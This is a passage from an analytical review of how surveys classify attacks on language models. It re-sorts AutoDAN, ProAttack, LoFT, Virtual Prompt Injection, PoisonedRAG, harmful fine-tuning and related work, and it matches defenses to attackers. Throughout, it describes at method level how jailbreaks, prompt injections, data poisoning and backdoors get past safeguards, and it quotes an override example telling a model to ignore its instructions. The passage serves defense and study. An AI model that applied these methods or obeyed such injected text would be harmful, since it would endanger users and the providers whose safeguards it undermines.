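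AutoDAN is the clearest case of the survey labeling an attack differently from the original paper. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) call AutoDAN a jailbreak attack in their title and describe its threat model. The attack starts from prompts that ordinary users wrote to talk ChatGPT out of its restrictions. A genetic algorithm then improves these prompts over many rounds by keeping the best, swapping sentences between them and rewording them. A prompt scores well if it makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. To calculate the score, attackers need the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so they usually have to run that model or a substitute.

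The full input is

$$T_i = \langle J_i, Q_i \rangle,$$

where $Q_i$ is a malicious question and $J_i$ is the jailbreak prompt. Both parts come from the attacker. The formula has no developer's instructions for the attacker to override and no document from a third party, so nothing in it corresponds to an injection.

The AutoDAN paper says that combining "the jailbreak prompt with malicious questions" can get past safety features. The survey by Chowdhury and colleagues restates this as "prompt injection attacks combined with malicious questions", though elsewhere it describes AutoDAN as building on jailbreak attacks. It also classifies GCG, the method AutoDAN was meant to improve on, as a jailbreak. GCG appends a computed string of mostly meaningless characters to a request.

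The other clear misfiling is ProAttack, which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, designed for models that classify text. Developers of such models sometimes wrap each example in a question, such as one asking for the sentiment of a sentence. ProAttack uses one particular wording of that question as the trigger. The training set is

$$D^{*} = \{(\text{PE}(x_i, p_c),\, y_i)\} \cup \{(\text{PE}(x_j, p_p),\, y_b)\},$$

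where PE wraps a text in a prompt, $p_c$ is the ordinary prompt, $p_p$ is the trigger prompt and $y_b$ is the label the attacker wants. The poisoned texts really do belong to class $y_b$, so anyone who checks the labels will find them correct. But the model learns to connect the wording with the label, and after training it gives that label to other texts wrapped in the same prompt.

On a standard collection of film-review sentences, ProAttack worked on 100% of the test examples for one of the models. Accuracy on ordinary examples was 91.68%, against 91.61% for a model trained with prompts and no poison. This is plainly a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues use that word in their title, and *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey, lists ProAttack under backdoor attacks. Chowdhury and colleagues discuss it under prompt injection, beneath the subheading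 "Manipulating Training Data", and conclude that prompt injection needs better handling. They probably misclassified it because the paper's title includes the word "prompt". In their summary table, ProAttack is the only injection row marked as purely model-based, which hints at the mistake.

ProAttack also shows how to handle an unstated field. Zhao and colleagues formally describe a poisoned dataset but don't specify who poisoned it. The attacker could be an outsider who contributes examples, a contractor who trains the model or a company that supplies ready-made models. Each would be planting behavior during training that waits for a trigger, so the attack is a backdoor in all three cases. The attacker's identity matters more for defense, since checking contributed examples won't stop a contractor who controls the whole training process.

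That leaves four papers. Tensor Trust, by Toyer and colleagues, is a collection of injection attacks and defenses from an online game, and it can stay. So can a general study of injection attacks and defenses by Yupei Liu and colleagues. Chowdhury and colleagues wrongly credit that study with HouYi, so their survey seems to attribute HouYi to two different groups, each led by someone named Liu. The other two papers are harder to place. Chowdhury and colleagues describe Propane as a framework for optimizing prompts automatically and mention no attacker. Prompt Packer hides attacks inside compound instructions, which sounds like jailbreaking, but their description does not establish whose instructions it overrides.

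### The data poisoning entries

The survey has eight entries under data poisoning. One of them, LoFT, is under the narrower heading of backdoor attacks. Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LoFT*, start from the problem that outsiders cannot see inside ChatGPT. An attacker can compute a GCG string on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, but it often doesn't, because the two models behave differently. LoFT makes the open model a better imitation. The attacker asks the closed model for sentences that resemble a harmful request, collects its answers to them and fine-tunes the open model on the result. The aim is to find

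$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(h_i)}\big[\text{Div}(f(x),\, g(x;\theta))\big],$$

where $f$ is the closed model, $g$ is the attacker's copy with adjustable numbers $\theta$, $\mathcal{N}(h_i)$ is the set of requests close to the harmful request $h_i$, and Div measures how far the two models' answers differ.

Only $g$ contains $\theta$, so the training changes the attacker's copy and leaves the target alone. Nobody tampers with the target's data or plants a trigger. The attacker ends up with a string to type into a chat window, which is a jailbreak. Shah and colleagues report that the extra training raised the attack success rate by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. Chowdhury and colleagues may have filed LoFT where they did because it involves fine-tuning, but they accurately describe it as a way of finding adversarial prompts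 and list it in their summary table as a black-box attack that works through prompts.

LoFT also shows why the goal field needs to be precise, since two papers can both list "harmful answers" as their goal and still count quite different things. Shah and colleagues checked 100 replies in two ways. A search for typical refusal phrases counted 94% as successful attacks, while human judges, who asked whether the reply was relevant and harmful, accepted 77.8% on average.

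In three of the entries, the attacker is a customer who fine-tunes the provider's model. Chowdhury and colleagues clearly meant to include such attacks, since they open the section by noting that companies such as OpenAI now let customers fine-tune their models. But these customers choose their own data, so the right label is harmful fine-tuning. One of the three, Qi and colleagues' paper on how fine-tuning compromises safety, could partly stay in the section because Chowdhury and colleagues mention that it also covers backdoor attacks. Another, by Zhan and colleagues, is about removing GPT-4's safeguards through fine-tuning.

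The third, by Chen and colleagues, has victims who are easier to identify than those of most harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on just ten pieces of personal information, GPT-3.5 disclosed 650 of 1,000 target items from its original training data, up from none. A refined method called Janus raised this to 699. The victims are the people whose details were in the original data, and they had no dealings with the customer or perhaps even with the provider.

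Chowdhury and colleagues caption their summary table as a list of attacks, but two of its entries are defenses by the survey's own descriptions. In their work on safety-tuned Llama models, Bianchi and colleagues found that models tuned too heavily to follow instructions can still produce harmful content, and proposed adding a set of safety examples to the training. ForgetFilter, by a different Zhao and colleagues, removes unsafe examples from fine-tuning data.

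Judging by its title, Lukas and colleagues' paper analyzes how models leak personal information, which is a privacy problem and doesn't require tampering with data. The last entry, AutoPoison, belongs here because it is an automated pipeline for poisoning training data. Chowdhury and colleagues list it as a backdoor attack but don't mention a trigger, so "data poisoning" is the safer label.

### The re-sorted table

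The table groups all 17 papers according to the six-field record. The rows for AutoDAN, HouYi, ProAttack, LoFT, Greshake and colleagues, and Perez and Ribeiro are based on the papers' own accounts. The other 11 are based on descriptions by Chowdhury and colleagues, except Lukas and Zhan, which are based on titles alone. Those 11 are provisional, because a mistake in a description would carry over into the record.

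| Entry | Survey's label | Attacker and access | Victim | Entry point and stage | Goal | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Injection | Third party who can publish or send text | Other users | Text the application reads, use | Data theft, fraud and others | Indirect injection |
| HouYi | Injection | User, public interface only | Company running the service | User's message, use | Stolen prompt, free use of the model | Direct injection |
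| Perez and Ribeiro | Injection, also jailbreak | User, interface only | Developer (inferred) | User's message, use | Chosen phrase or leaked prompt | Direct injection |
| Tensor Trust | Injection | Player in a game | Not stated | Message, use | Not stated | Injection |
| Yupei Liu's study | Injection | Not stated | Not stated | Application's input, use | Not stated | Injection |
| AutoPoison | Poisoning | Not stated, can add training data | Not stated | Training data, training | Changed behavior | Data poisoning |
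| ProAttack | Injection | Not stated, can alter training data | Not stated | Training data, training | Chosen label when the trigger appears | Backdoor |
| AutoDAN | Injection | User, needs word probabilities | Not stated | User's message, use | Answers to forbidden questions | Jailbreak |
| LoFT | Poisoning | User, can query the target | Not stated | User's message, use | Answers to harmful requests | Jailbreak |
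| Janus | Poisoning | Customer who can fine-tune | People in the original data | Customer's own examples, training | Personal information | Harmful fine-tuning |
| Qi's study | Poisoning | Customer who can fine-tune, sometimes with no bad intent | Not stated | Customer's own examples, training | Weaker safeguards | Harmful fine-tuning |
| Zhan's study | Poisoning | Customer who can fine-tune | Not stated | Customer's own examples, training | Safeguards removed | Harmful fine-tuning |
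| Safety-tuned Llamas | Poisoning | None | None | Does not apply | Safer model | Defense |
| ForgetFilter | Poisoning | None | None | Does not apply | Safer fine-tuning | Defense |
| Lukas's study | Poisoning | Not stated | People in the data (inferred) | Not stated | Personal information | Privacy leak |
| Propane | Injection | None described | None described | Not stated | Better prompts | Unclear |
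| Prompt Packer | Injection | Not stated | Not stated | Message, use | Not stated | Unclear, perhaps jailbreak |

Nine of the 17 papers move to a different category, six stay and two are unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues' summary table omits AutoDAN and HouYi, and of its 15 rows, eight move and five stay. Data poisoning loses the most papers, with only AutoPoison remaining of its eight. These totals exclude Perez and Ribeiro's duplicate entry under jailbreaks.

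The papers that stay under injection still need sorting. Chowdhury and colleagues group the papers by Greshake and colleagues and by Perez and Ribeiro under the subheading "Objective Manipulation", although the user is the victim in the first and the attacker in the second.

### How far another reader could disagree

Some of these nine moves depend on how terms are defined, and a reader who defined them differently would count fewer. The three customer fine-tuning papers would return to their original category if "poisoning" meant any training on harmful examples, as it does in OWASP's 2026 list.

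The two defenses and Lukas's study could go back under the heading if it named a topic. Chowdhury and colleagues do introduce the section as covering the effects of poisoning on safety during training, "including privacy risks". That grouping works in the survey's prose but not in a table of attacks, where anyone who counts the rows will count ForgetFilter, a defense, as a threat.

AutoDAN could stay in the injection category under OWASP's broad definition. Greshake and colleagues write that malicious users employ prompt injection to "circumvent content restrictions", which describes AutoDAN well enough. But by that definition, all eight rows that Chowdhury and colleagues label jailbreaks would also be injections, and the survey would need two categories instead of three.

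Even with all these concessions, two papers still belong in a different category. ProAttack alters training data, which no usual definition of prompt injection covers. LoFT computes a string on the attacker's own copy of a model, which no usual definition of a backdoor covers. The survey therefore misclassifies both, whereas its placement of the other seven is a matter of terminology, with better arguments for some placements than for others.

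A reader could reasonably mark the attacker in the HouYi row as unclear. Liu and colleagues' threat model has a malicious user, but their example of simple injection is an adversary who adds a command to somebody else's request for a news summary, which makes the user the victim. The table follows the threat model because the tests on the 36 services did.

### What the defenses seem to cover

Chowdhury and colleagues divide defenses into external ones, which filter a model's inputs or outputs, and internal ones, which train the model further. They divide the filters into those that stop gradient-based jailbreaks, in which a program uses the model's internals to compute an attack string, and those that stop manual jailbreaks, which people write. Among internal defenses, they describe three forms of safety tuning, all of which teach the model to give safe answers.

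Chowdhury and colleagues introduce all this as a set of strategies for protecting language models, without mentioning prompt injection, poisoning or backdoors. A reader who has just read about three categories of attack could easily assume that the defenses apply to all three. However, both subheadings for filters contain the word "jailbreaks", and near the end of the survey they warn that defenses may work differently "against specific attacks".

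The email company from the earlier example might then buy a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. The filter can catch GCG's gibberish, but not a stranger's instruction to forward last month's invoices, because that is ordinary English. The company might add Llama Guard, which sorts messages by a list of harmful categories, but a request to forward invoices isn't harmful content.

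Safety tuning has the same gap, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which presents work from 2022, notes that developers had used training on human feedback to create ChatGPT but had not yet applied it to prompt injection. Chowdhury and colleagues cite no such use either. More capable models did not automatically resist injection. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, injection succeeded 58.6% of the time against the most capable version of GPT-3 and 13.8% of the time against the least capable, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's.

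The filters would not help against ProAttack either. Its trigger is a normal question about the sentiment of a sentence, and the result is a wrong label, which no list of harmful content would include. Safety tuning would not help because it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and ProAttack doesn't involve any. Safety tuning also fails against customers who fine-tune a model, because they remove it. A provider that hosts the model can still filter its output, but someone who runs their own copy can leave the filter out.

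Even for jailbreaks, the division between gradient-based and manual attacks doesn't fit every method. PAIR, the first method that Chowdhury and colleagues describe in their jailbreak section, is neither. It uses one language model to rewrite prompts until one of them jailbreaks another model, often in fewer than 20 attempts. AutoDAN is a worse problem, because Chowdhury and colleagues call it gradient-based although its inventors chose a genetic algorithm to avoid relying on gradients. The matching defenses include several perplexity filters, a type of defense that Liu, Xu and colleagues built AutoDAN to get past.

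The survey does contain a few defenses against the other attacks, but they appear alongside the attacks themselves. In the injection section, Chowdhury and colleagues mention that Perez and Ribeiro looked at stop sequences, which cut off a model's output at a chosen marker, and at checking results afterwards. Tensor Trust includes defenses that players wrote. In their conclusion, Chowdhury and colleagues list "data filtering" among the mitigation strategies the survey covers, but the only filters in their mitigation section are for inputs and outputs. ForgetFilter, which protects training data, is in the table of attacks, under poisoning.

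## Checking how other surveys group the attacks

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their survey before the field had a settled vocabulary, so their mistakes may say little about surveys in general. Seven other works from 2023 to 2026 group the same attacks in seven ways:

- The 2023 *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, by Shayegani and colleagues, has separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the second begins by explaining the difference.
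- Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, cover injection and jailbreaking in one chapter. Data poisoning is in the next, along with small changes to a model's input.
- Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, sort mainly by phase, with poisoning and backdoors under training, and jailbreaks and injection under use.
- Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, classify only jailbreaks, in seven families. They call one family data poisoning.
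- Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning with backdoors as three parallel threats.
- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, rank attacks on a scale of five levels and put jailbreaking one level above direct injection.
- Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attacks by stage in a system's life and also by seven kinds of attacker.

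Zhang and colleagues call their work an analytical review rather than a systematic survey, and Giarrusso and colleagues present a taxonomy with a new dataset of attacks. Both still offer classifications that a survey writer might copy.

The seven works were chosen because they differ enough for a useful comparison, so they can't show how common each way of grouping the attacks is. Finding that out would take a systematic count of surveys picked by a fixed rule.

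Surveys differ in whether the researchers identify the attacker and the victim of each attack, whether they match each defense to an attack, and whether they seem to classify any attack by its name alone.

| Work | Attacker and victim | Defenses tied to attacks | Attacks placed by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | In some examples, but the general scheme covers only access and goals | Some, but the defense chapter goes by type of model | Virtual Prompt Injection, arguably |
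| Li and Fung | In general terms, with victims mainly under misuse | Some, with a separate chapter for defenses | No clear case, since injection and jailbreaking share a heading |
| Xu and Parhi | Often the attacker's access, rarely the victim | Yes, for many of the attacks under training | PoisonedRAG and instruction backdoors |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | The attacker is always the user, with no victim | Only the detection of jailbreaks | A "data poisoning" that happens in conversation |
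| Yang and colleagues | In general terms | Headings for jailbreaks and injection, none for poisoned language models | Poisoned document collections |
| Zhang and colleagues | Access at each level, but "victim" means the AI system | In a separate chapter | PoisonedRAG, in one of its two places |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Attacker yes, victim no | Yes, by attacker and by stage | No clear case |

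### A prompt injection with no prompt

Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack by Yan and colleagues, is a good test because two of the surveys classify it differently. Suppose an attacker wants a model to disparage a certain newspaper whenever people ask about the news. The attacker collects questions about the news, adds an instruction to each one to treat the newspaper as unreliable, and has a language model answer them. The attacker then deletes the added instructions and slips the original questions, paired with the slanted answers, into the data that a developer uses to teach a model to follow instructions.

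Xu and Parhi write the procedure as

$$r_i = M(t_i \oplus p), \qquad D_{VPI} = \{(t_1, r_1), (t_2, r_2), \ldots, (t_n, r_n)\},$$

where $t_i$ is a question, $p$ is the added instruction or "virtual prompt", $\oplus$ joins the two, $M$ is whoever or whatever writes the answers, and $r_i$ is the resulting answer. The virtual prompt $p$ shapes the answers but does not appear in the poisoned data $D_{VPI}$. It doesn't appear when people use the model either. A user types an ordinary question about the news, and the model answers as if the instruction were there.

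Shayegani and colleagues report that the attack worked consistently with only 0.1% of the instruction-tuning data poisoned, about 52 examples for the Alpaca model. In a demonstration with questions about Joe Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 40%.

This attack is a backdoor because the attacker tampers with training data and a topic acts as the trigger. Xu and Parhi list it as one. Shayegani and colleagues put it under prompt injection, although their heading includes the words "Training Time" and they say that data poisoning and backdoors inspired the attack.

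This grouping makes sense for a reader interested in ways to make a model disparage a newspaper. The same survey describes how Greshake and colleagues biased a model against the New York Times with text that the model retrieved, and Virtual Prompt Injection can produce the same bias by poisoning the training data. But an attacker who plants text on web pages has to guess which pages the model will read, while one who poisons the training data does not.

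The grouping also fits the survey's general scheme, which describes each attack by the attacker's access, the source of the hostile material, the type of attack and the goal. Training data counts as a source, so Virtual Prompt Injection could be an injection that enters through training. But it doesn't fit the survey's definition of injection, in which the model mistakes input data for instructions, because the input in this attack is an ordinary question with no hostile instruction in it.

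A developer who follows the section heading might screen emails and web pages, and would find nothing. The defense has to start with the training data, as Shayegani and colleagues say a few paragraphs later. They warn against trusting public instruction-tuning datasets and mention using a stronger model to remove low-quality examples, though they want more evidence that such filters work on data an attacker has prepared carefully. Xu and Parhi are more confident, reporting that filtering the training data by quality can effectively mitigate the attack. The two surveys therefore point to much the same defense under different labels, which would mislead someone who copies only the headings into a table but not someone who reads the full passage in either survey.

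### Poisoning without training data

"Poisoning" is a more confusing term than "injection" in these works. At least five of the seven use "poisoning" for attacks that don't alter the training data.

The most surprising use of "data poisoning" is in the jailbreak taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues. In their "Data Poisoning Attacks" family, the user escalates gradually over several messages, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, or plants false premises. The researchers asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a fairly small model trained on Italian and English text, in two-hour sessions. They labeled the resulting 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, by technique. The students used techniques from this family in 198 conversations and succeeded in 34 (17.2%), the highest success rate of the seven families.

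The attacks in that exercise were jailbreaks, as the paper's title indicates. The user carried them out through their own messages, without touching any training data, and each attack ended with the conversation. But a survey writer collecting success rates could easily enter "data poisoning, 17.2%" next to the figures for Virtual Prompt Injection. The term "context contamination", which Shayegani and colleagues use for attacks that prepare the conversation so that the model is more likely to misbehave later, would avoid this confusion.

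PoisonedRAG is a harder case. Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), searching a collection of documents and giving the model the best matches along with the user's question. The attacker picks a question, writes documents for it and gets them into the collection. Xu and Parhi explain that the search must find each document when somebody asks the question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. In their example, the attacker gets the model to name the wrong person as the head of Apple. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 90% with five malicious documents per question.

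The model itself never changes. If the company deletes the five documents, the attack stops, whereas deleting poisoned examples from a training set does nothing for a model that has already learned from them. Yet the surveys disagree about where PoisonedRAG belongs:

- Xu and Parhi put it under training, in a group of attacks that they describe as requiring full access to the training data.
- Yang and colleagues define poisoning and backdoor attacks as manipulating training data. The same paragraph then covers attacks on document collections, including one by other researchers that they describe as "training-free".
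- Zhang and colleagues list PoisonedRAG under data poisoning and again under indirect prompt injection.
- Hashemi Natanzi and Tang have no entry for PoisonedRAG in their table of attackers, but they put the poisoning of retrieval collections beside indirect injection, as something done by people who control outside content.

The last placement is the most useful for a company that runs such an application, because the same person could do both things by getting a document into the collection. But a poisoned document can work by stating something false, without giving the model any instruction, and then it isn't an injection in the strict sense.

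Xu and Parhi also include *instruction backdoors* under training. The attacker supplies a customized model whose prompt contains a hidden rule, such as giving a certain label to every sentence that contains a certain word. The attack has a trigger, as a backdoor does, but involves no training, so someone who inspects the prompt can find the rule. Xu and Parhi seem to have grouped it under training because it is called a backdoor.

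Still, this misplacement is less misleading than it could be, because Xu and Parhi often describe a suitable defense right after the attack. For PoisonedRAG, they describe TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved documents by similarity to filter out malicious ones, then uses the model's internal knowledge to resolve conflicts among the rest. For instruction backdoors, they mention checking the prompt sentence by sentence for suspicious intentions and adding an instruction to disregard hidden rules. Neither defense involves training data.

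### Jailbreaking and injection as one, two or a ladder

Li and Fung describe injection and jailbreaking under one heading, as input that overrides a model's intended prompt or its built-in safety rules. Their first example combines both attacks by telling the model to ignore its instructions and explain how to hack a computer. Using one heading keeps them from misclassifying an attack as one or the other, but readers can't tell which kind a result is about. For instance, one method they cover has "prompt injection" in its name, but they report its results as 90% jailbreak success on GPT-4 and Gemini.

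Their chapter divisions cause a different problem, because one attack can appear in several chapters. Imprompter, which uses disguised strings of tokens to extract personal data from chats, appears under injection, under small changes to a model's input and under misuse by criminals. A reader counting examples to see which threats are growing would count it three times.

A chapter on misuse is still a good idea, because it covers what criminals do with a model's output and whom it affects, such as the people who receive phishing emails. Li and Fung cite a study by Saha Roy and colleagues in which models wrote working phishing emails and copied the websites of well-known brands, often without any complicated jailbreak. So some of the harm blamed on jailbreaking needs no jailbreak, and a survey organized entirely by attack would leave it out.

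In the Italian dataset, the word "jailbreak" also covers prompt injection. Giarrusso and colleagues gave the students nine tasks, and in three of them the aim was to break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, reveal a hidden word or extract parts of the prompt. Willison would call these prompt injection, because the rules came from a developer and not from safety training. The students succeeded in 185 conversations. When the researchers later tested GPT-5 as a jailbreak detector, they kept only the successes and dropped those three tasks because they considered malicious intent subjective there, which left 91 conversations. So slightly more than half of the successful "jailbreaks" broke a developer's rules, and the success rates for the seven families, including the 17.2%, mix the two kinds of attack. The researchers note that the arbitrary-rule task had an unusually high success rate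 of 48%, which skewed the overall results.

Yang and colleagues cover jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, so a reader can easily look up the attacks and defenses for each. But the defenses they list don't always match the attack. One of their injection defenses is a perplexity check by Alon and Kamfonas, based on the finding that adversarial suffixes look more improbable than normal text. Those suffixes are computed strings like the ones produced by GCG, a jailbreak method. A prompt injection can be an email that politely asks an assistant to forward some invoices, which isn't improbable text. The check doesn't cover all jailbreaks either, since Yang and colleagues describe, earlier in the same chapter, jailbreaks written to be readable so that they get past perplexity filters.

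The survey's third threat, backdoors, has no heading among the defenses for language models. The paragraph on attacks includes two defenses against backdoors. One removes some of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. For models that also process images, the survey does have a heading for defenses against backdoors and poisoning. A reader who looked only at the list of defenses for language models could conclude that there are none against backdoors.

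One of the survey's figures also separates the three parallel threats. It shows jailbreaks and backdoors as attacks on language models, on models that also process images, and on image generators, but puts prompt injection under "Other Attacks". This makes sense for a chapter that covers both text and images, but a reader who skims the figure may mistake prompt injection, a leading threat to email assistants, for a minor one.

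Zhang and colleagues object that most classifications list attacks side by side and don't address whether they form a progression. They build a scale based on what access the attacker needs, how much the attacked system can do by itself and how far the damage spreads. They put direct injection at level 1, jailbreaking at level 2, indirect injection at level 3, attacks on agents through their tools at level 4 and attacks that pass between agents at level 5.

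The upper part of the scale is convincing. A planted web page reaches people the attacker has never met, and an agent with access to files and payments can do more damage than a chatbot. The step from level 1 to level 2 is much less convincing. The table that defines the levels lists "direct model input" as the requirement for direct injection and "crafted adversarial input" for jailbreaking, but anyone who can type into a chatbot can do either. Some jailbreaks require more, such as GCG, which computes its string from a model's internals, but a persona prompt needs only a chat window. The table also limits the effect of direct injection to a single output and extends that of jailbreaking to a whole session, but the effect depends on the application. A user who talks a shop's agent into issuing a refund does more lasting damage than one who gets a chatbot to write something offensive.

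Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by objective elsewhere in the same chapter, where injection takes over what the system is doing and jailbreaking gets past its safety measures. This difference is no reason to rank one above the other. They also say that the levels are partly independent, that several can occur together, and that the scale does not describe how any real attacker proceeds. These caveats are fair, but a reader who sees only the numbered table will miss them and could reasonably spend money on jailbreaks before direct injections.

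Evidence in the same review suggests that no single scale would work for both attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite the BIPIA benchmark, where more capable models were more vulnerable to indirect injection (a correlation of 0.64), but add that more capable models generally do better on standard safety tests. If that holds, moving an email assistant to a better model could make it harder to jailbreak but easier for a stranger to command. Yet the review's summary table gives "PI & jailbreaks" a single success rate of about 50% within ten attempts, which is hard for a developer to use. The figure comes from the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

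### The people in the examples

In Zhang and colleagues' scale of "victim agency", the victim is the AI system. The scale runs from passively consuming content to carrying out many steps with permission to use tools, and it does not include the user whose files leak.

Shayegani and colleagues begin much better, with three short examples. Alice manipulates a model into explaining how to build a bomb. Bob uses a shopping assistant in his browser, and Charlie, a dishonest seller, hides text or images in a product page so that the assistant will recommend the product. Dana unknowingly gives her programming assistant an adversarial example, which makes it write vulnerable code. Alice is an attacker with no named victim, Bob is Charlie's victim, and Dana is the victim of an unnamed attacker.

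These examples show that training a model to refuse dangerous requests might stop Alice but would do nothing for Bob. However, the survey's general scheme classifies attacks by access, source, type and goal, and has no category for who the attacker is or who gets hurt. Some of the goals hint at this, such as making a model produce code that harms the person who runs it.

### Seven kinds of attacker

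Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come closest to keeping the people in view. They argue that the name of an attack isn't enough, and that developers also need to know where it arises, which boundary between trusted and untrusted parties failed, what the model had the power to do and how defenses should work together. Their main tool is a table of seven attackers, slightly shortened here:

| Attacker | What they can reach | Typical attacks | Defenses |
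|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box prompt user | Can send prompts and see replies | Jailbreaks, prompt leaking, using up resources | Refusal training, rate limits, output filters, abuse monitoring, injection detectors |
| Adaptive query adversary | Can send many queries and learn from the replies | Searching for suffixes, copying the model, probing for private data | Query limits, anomaly detection, randomized defenses, privacy audits |
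| External-content adversary | Controls web pages, emails, documents or code that an application may read | Indirect injection, poisoned document collections, malicious tool results | Provenance labels, approved sources, isolated context, retrieval filters, least privilege |
| Corpus or data adversary | Can influence training or evaluation data | Poisoning, backdoors, contaminated benchmarks | Data provenance, removing duplicates, signed datasets, scans for poison, private tests |
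| Fine-tuning adversary | Can supply tuning data, add-on modules or model updates | Weaker safeguards, hidden triggers, policy drift | Safety regression tests, scans of add-ons, signed updates, restricted fine-tuning |
| Supply-chain adversary | Can tamper with model files, software packages or plug-ins | Compromised files, malicious loading code | Signed files, sandboxes, lists of components, dependency scans |
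| Insider or operator | Has privileged access to logs, prompts, data or settings | Data theft, unsafe policy changes, abuse of logs | Separated duties, audit logs, access control, approvals |

Provenance labels record where a piece of text came from. Least privilege means giving an application only the access it needs.

Unlike Chowdhury and colleagues' survey, the first and third rows list different defenses for the user and for the stranger who sends an email. The user's row includes refusal training but not least privilege, and the stranger's row includes least privilege but not refusal training. An email company can find the attacker it worries about most and read across that row without first deciding what to call the attack.

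But the table has no column for the victim, which causes problems in two rows. The first row, like Verma and colleagues, groups a user who wants a phishing email with one who wants to steal a shop chatbot's prompt, although the shop is the victim only in the second case. The row also lists all the defenses together, even though refusal training is meant for the first user and rate limits might slow down both.

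The fine-tuning row has a more serious version of the same problem. It covers both a customer who trains away a model's refusals for his own use and a stranger who publishes an add-on module with a hidden trigger for others to install. Signed updates help people who might install the stranger's module, but they don't stop the customer, who would sign his own work. Restricting fine-tuning stops some customers but not a stranger who trains on his own computer. Zhang and colleagues similarly group malicious files on public model hubs with the cheap removal of safeguards, under the heading of supply chains. They report that researchers stripped the safety training from an open model for less than $200, and that ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

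### Whether attack names should exclude each other

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang choose not to treat attack categories as mutually exclusive, because real attacks combine several of them. In their example, an indirect injection arrives in a poisoned document, is disguised with odd Unicode characters, makes the model reveal its prompt and then uses a tool with more power than it needs.

The example is realistic, and it rules out a scheme in which each attack gets exactly one name. But its parts describe different aspects of the attack. The poisoned document is how the attack arrives, the odd characters are a disguise, the leaked prompt is a result, and the powerful tool is a weakness in the application. A record with a separate field for each aspect can hold all of them without overlap. The names conflict only when a survey treats them as alternatives in a single list.

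Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come close to this solution. They record five things about each paper: the stage, the security objective at risk, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the layer of defense. But their list of mechanisms mixes injection, which is a way of getting a model to obey, with jailbreaking, which they define by its goal, and prompt leakage, which is an outcome. One attack can easily be all three. They also write that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection", which leaves open whether a jailbreak on a model without a system prompt is an injection.

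Their argument still leaves some boundaries between attack types clear. ProAttack, the backdoor that Chowdhury and colleagues listed under injection, requires changes to training data and includes no injection. Allowing several labels per attack helps with attacks that have several parts, but labeling ProAttack as injection would still be wrong.

Following an attack through its stages is useful because each stage gives defenders another chance to intervene. In the example, the company could check where the document came from, notice that the reply contains its own prompt, or deny the tool the extra power. Any one of these might prevent the worst outcome. A survey that classified the attack only as prompt injection would probably mention only the first of these defenses.

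### By name, technique, attacker or stage

Most readers look things up by name, so a survey organized by name, like the one by Yang and colleagues, is the easiest to use. Databases also index papers by name. But one name can come to cover different attacks. "Poisoning" can mean tampering with training data, planting a document or escalating a conversation, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang extend the list to tool descriptions, stored memories, test sets and monitoring logs. They also complain that "prompt injection" covers too much, because the hostile text may come from the user, a retrieved page, the model's saved memory or another tool's output.

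Grouping attacks by technique shows how hostile text is put together, which a detector has to recognize. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy helps with detection, using 91 Italian conversations. GPT-5 noticed 65.9% of the jailbreak attempts without help and 78.0% when its prompt included the taxonomy. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts it had missed before and missed 2 it had caught, a small but encouraging improvement. However, the technique doesn't show who wrote the text, since a user and a stranger can use the same wording. Techniques also overlap. Most of the Italian conversations needed several labels, and Zhang and colleagues note that AutoDAN belongs to two of their five types of jailbreak.

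Arranging attacks by lifecycle stage is useful inside a company because different teams control different stages. The people who collect training data can read about that stage and skip the rest. But jailbreaks and direct injection, two of the attacks that most need separating, happen at the same stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's second table, which sorts by stage, puts them in one row, "prompting and inference", with one pooled list of defenses that runs from prompt hardening to refusal calibration. Another row combines poisoned instruction data, which is usually a stranger's work, with fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which is often a customer's. Sorting by stage also doesn't prevent an attack's name from influencing where it is placed, since Xu and Parhi sort this way and still put PoisonedRAG under training.

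Sorting attacks by attacker is the best basis for choosing defenses, because no other arrangement reliably separates the user from a stranger. But many papers never state who the attacker is, and real attackers change roles. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe one who begins as an ordinary user, plants a web page, waits for an agent to read it and uses the agent's behavior to gain more access. A survey can handle this by describing each step under the attacker's role at the time. Sorting by attacker also leaves out the victims, which is easier to fix by adding a column for them.

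A survey writer who must pick one order should therefore organize the chapters by attacker, unless the survey is mainly for people who build detectors, who need techniques first. The attack names can go in an index. A good entry for "poisoning" would list separate pages for training data, document collections and conversations, each with a different defense.

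## Matching defenses to jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. They want content that the provider forbids, and they can reword the request after a refusal. The forbidden content has to appear in the request or the answer, though it may be disguised, so the provider can use software to scan both for it. The attacker usually has an account, which the provider can limit or close, and repeated attempts leave a record.

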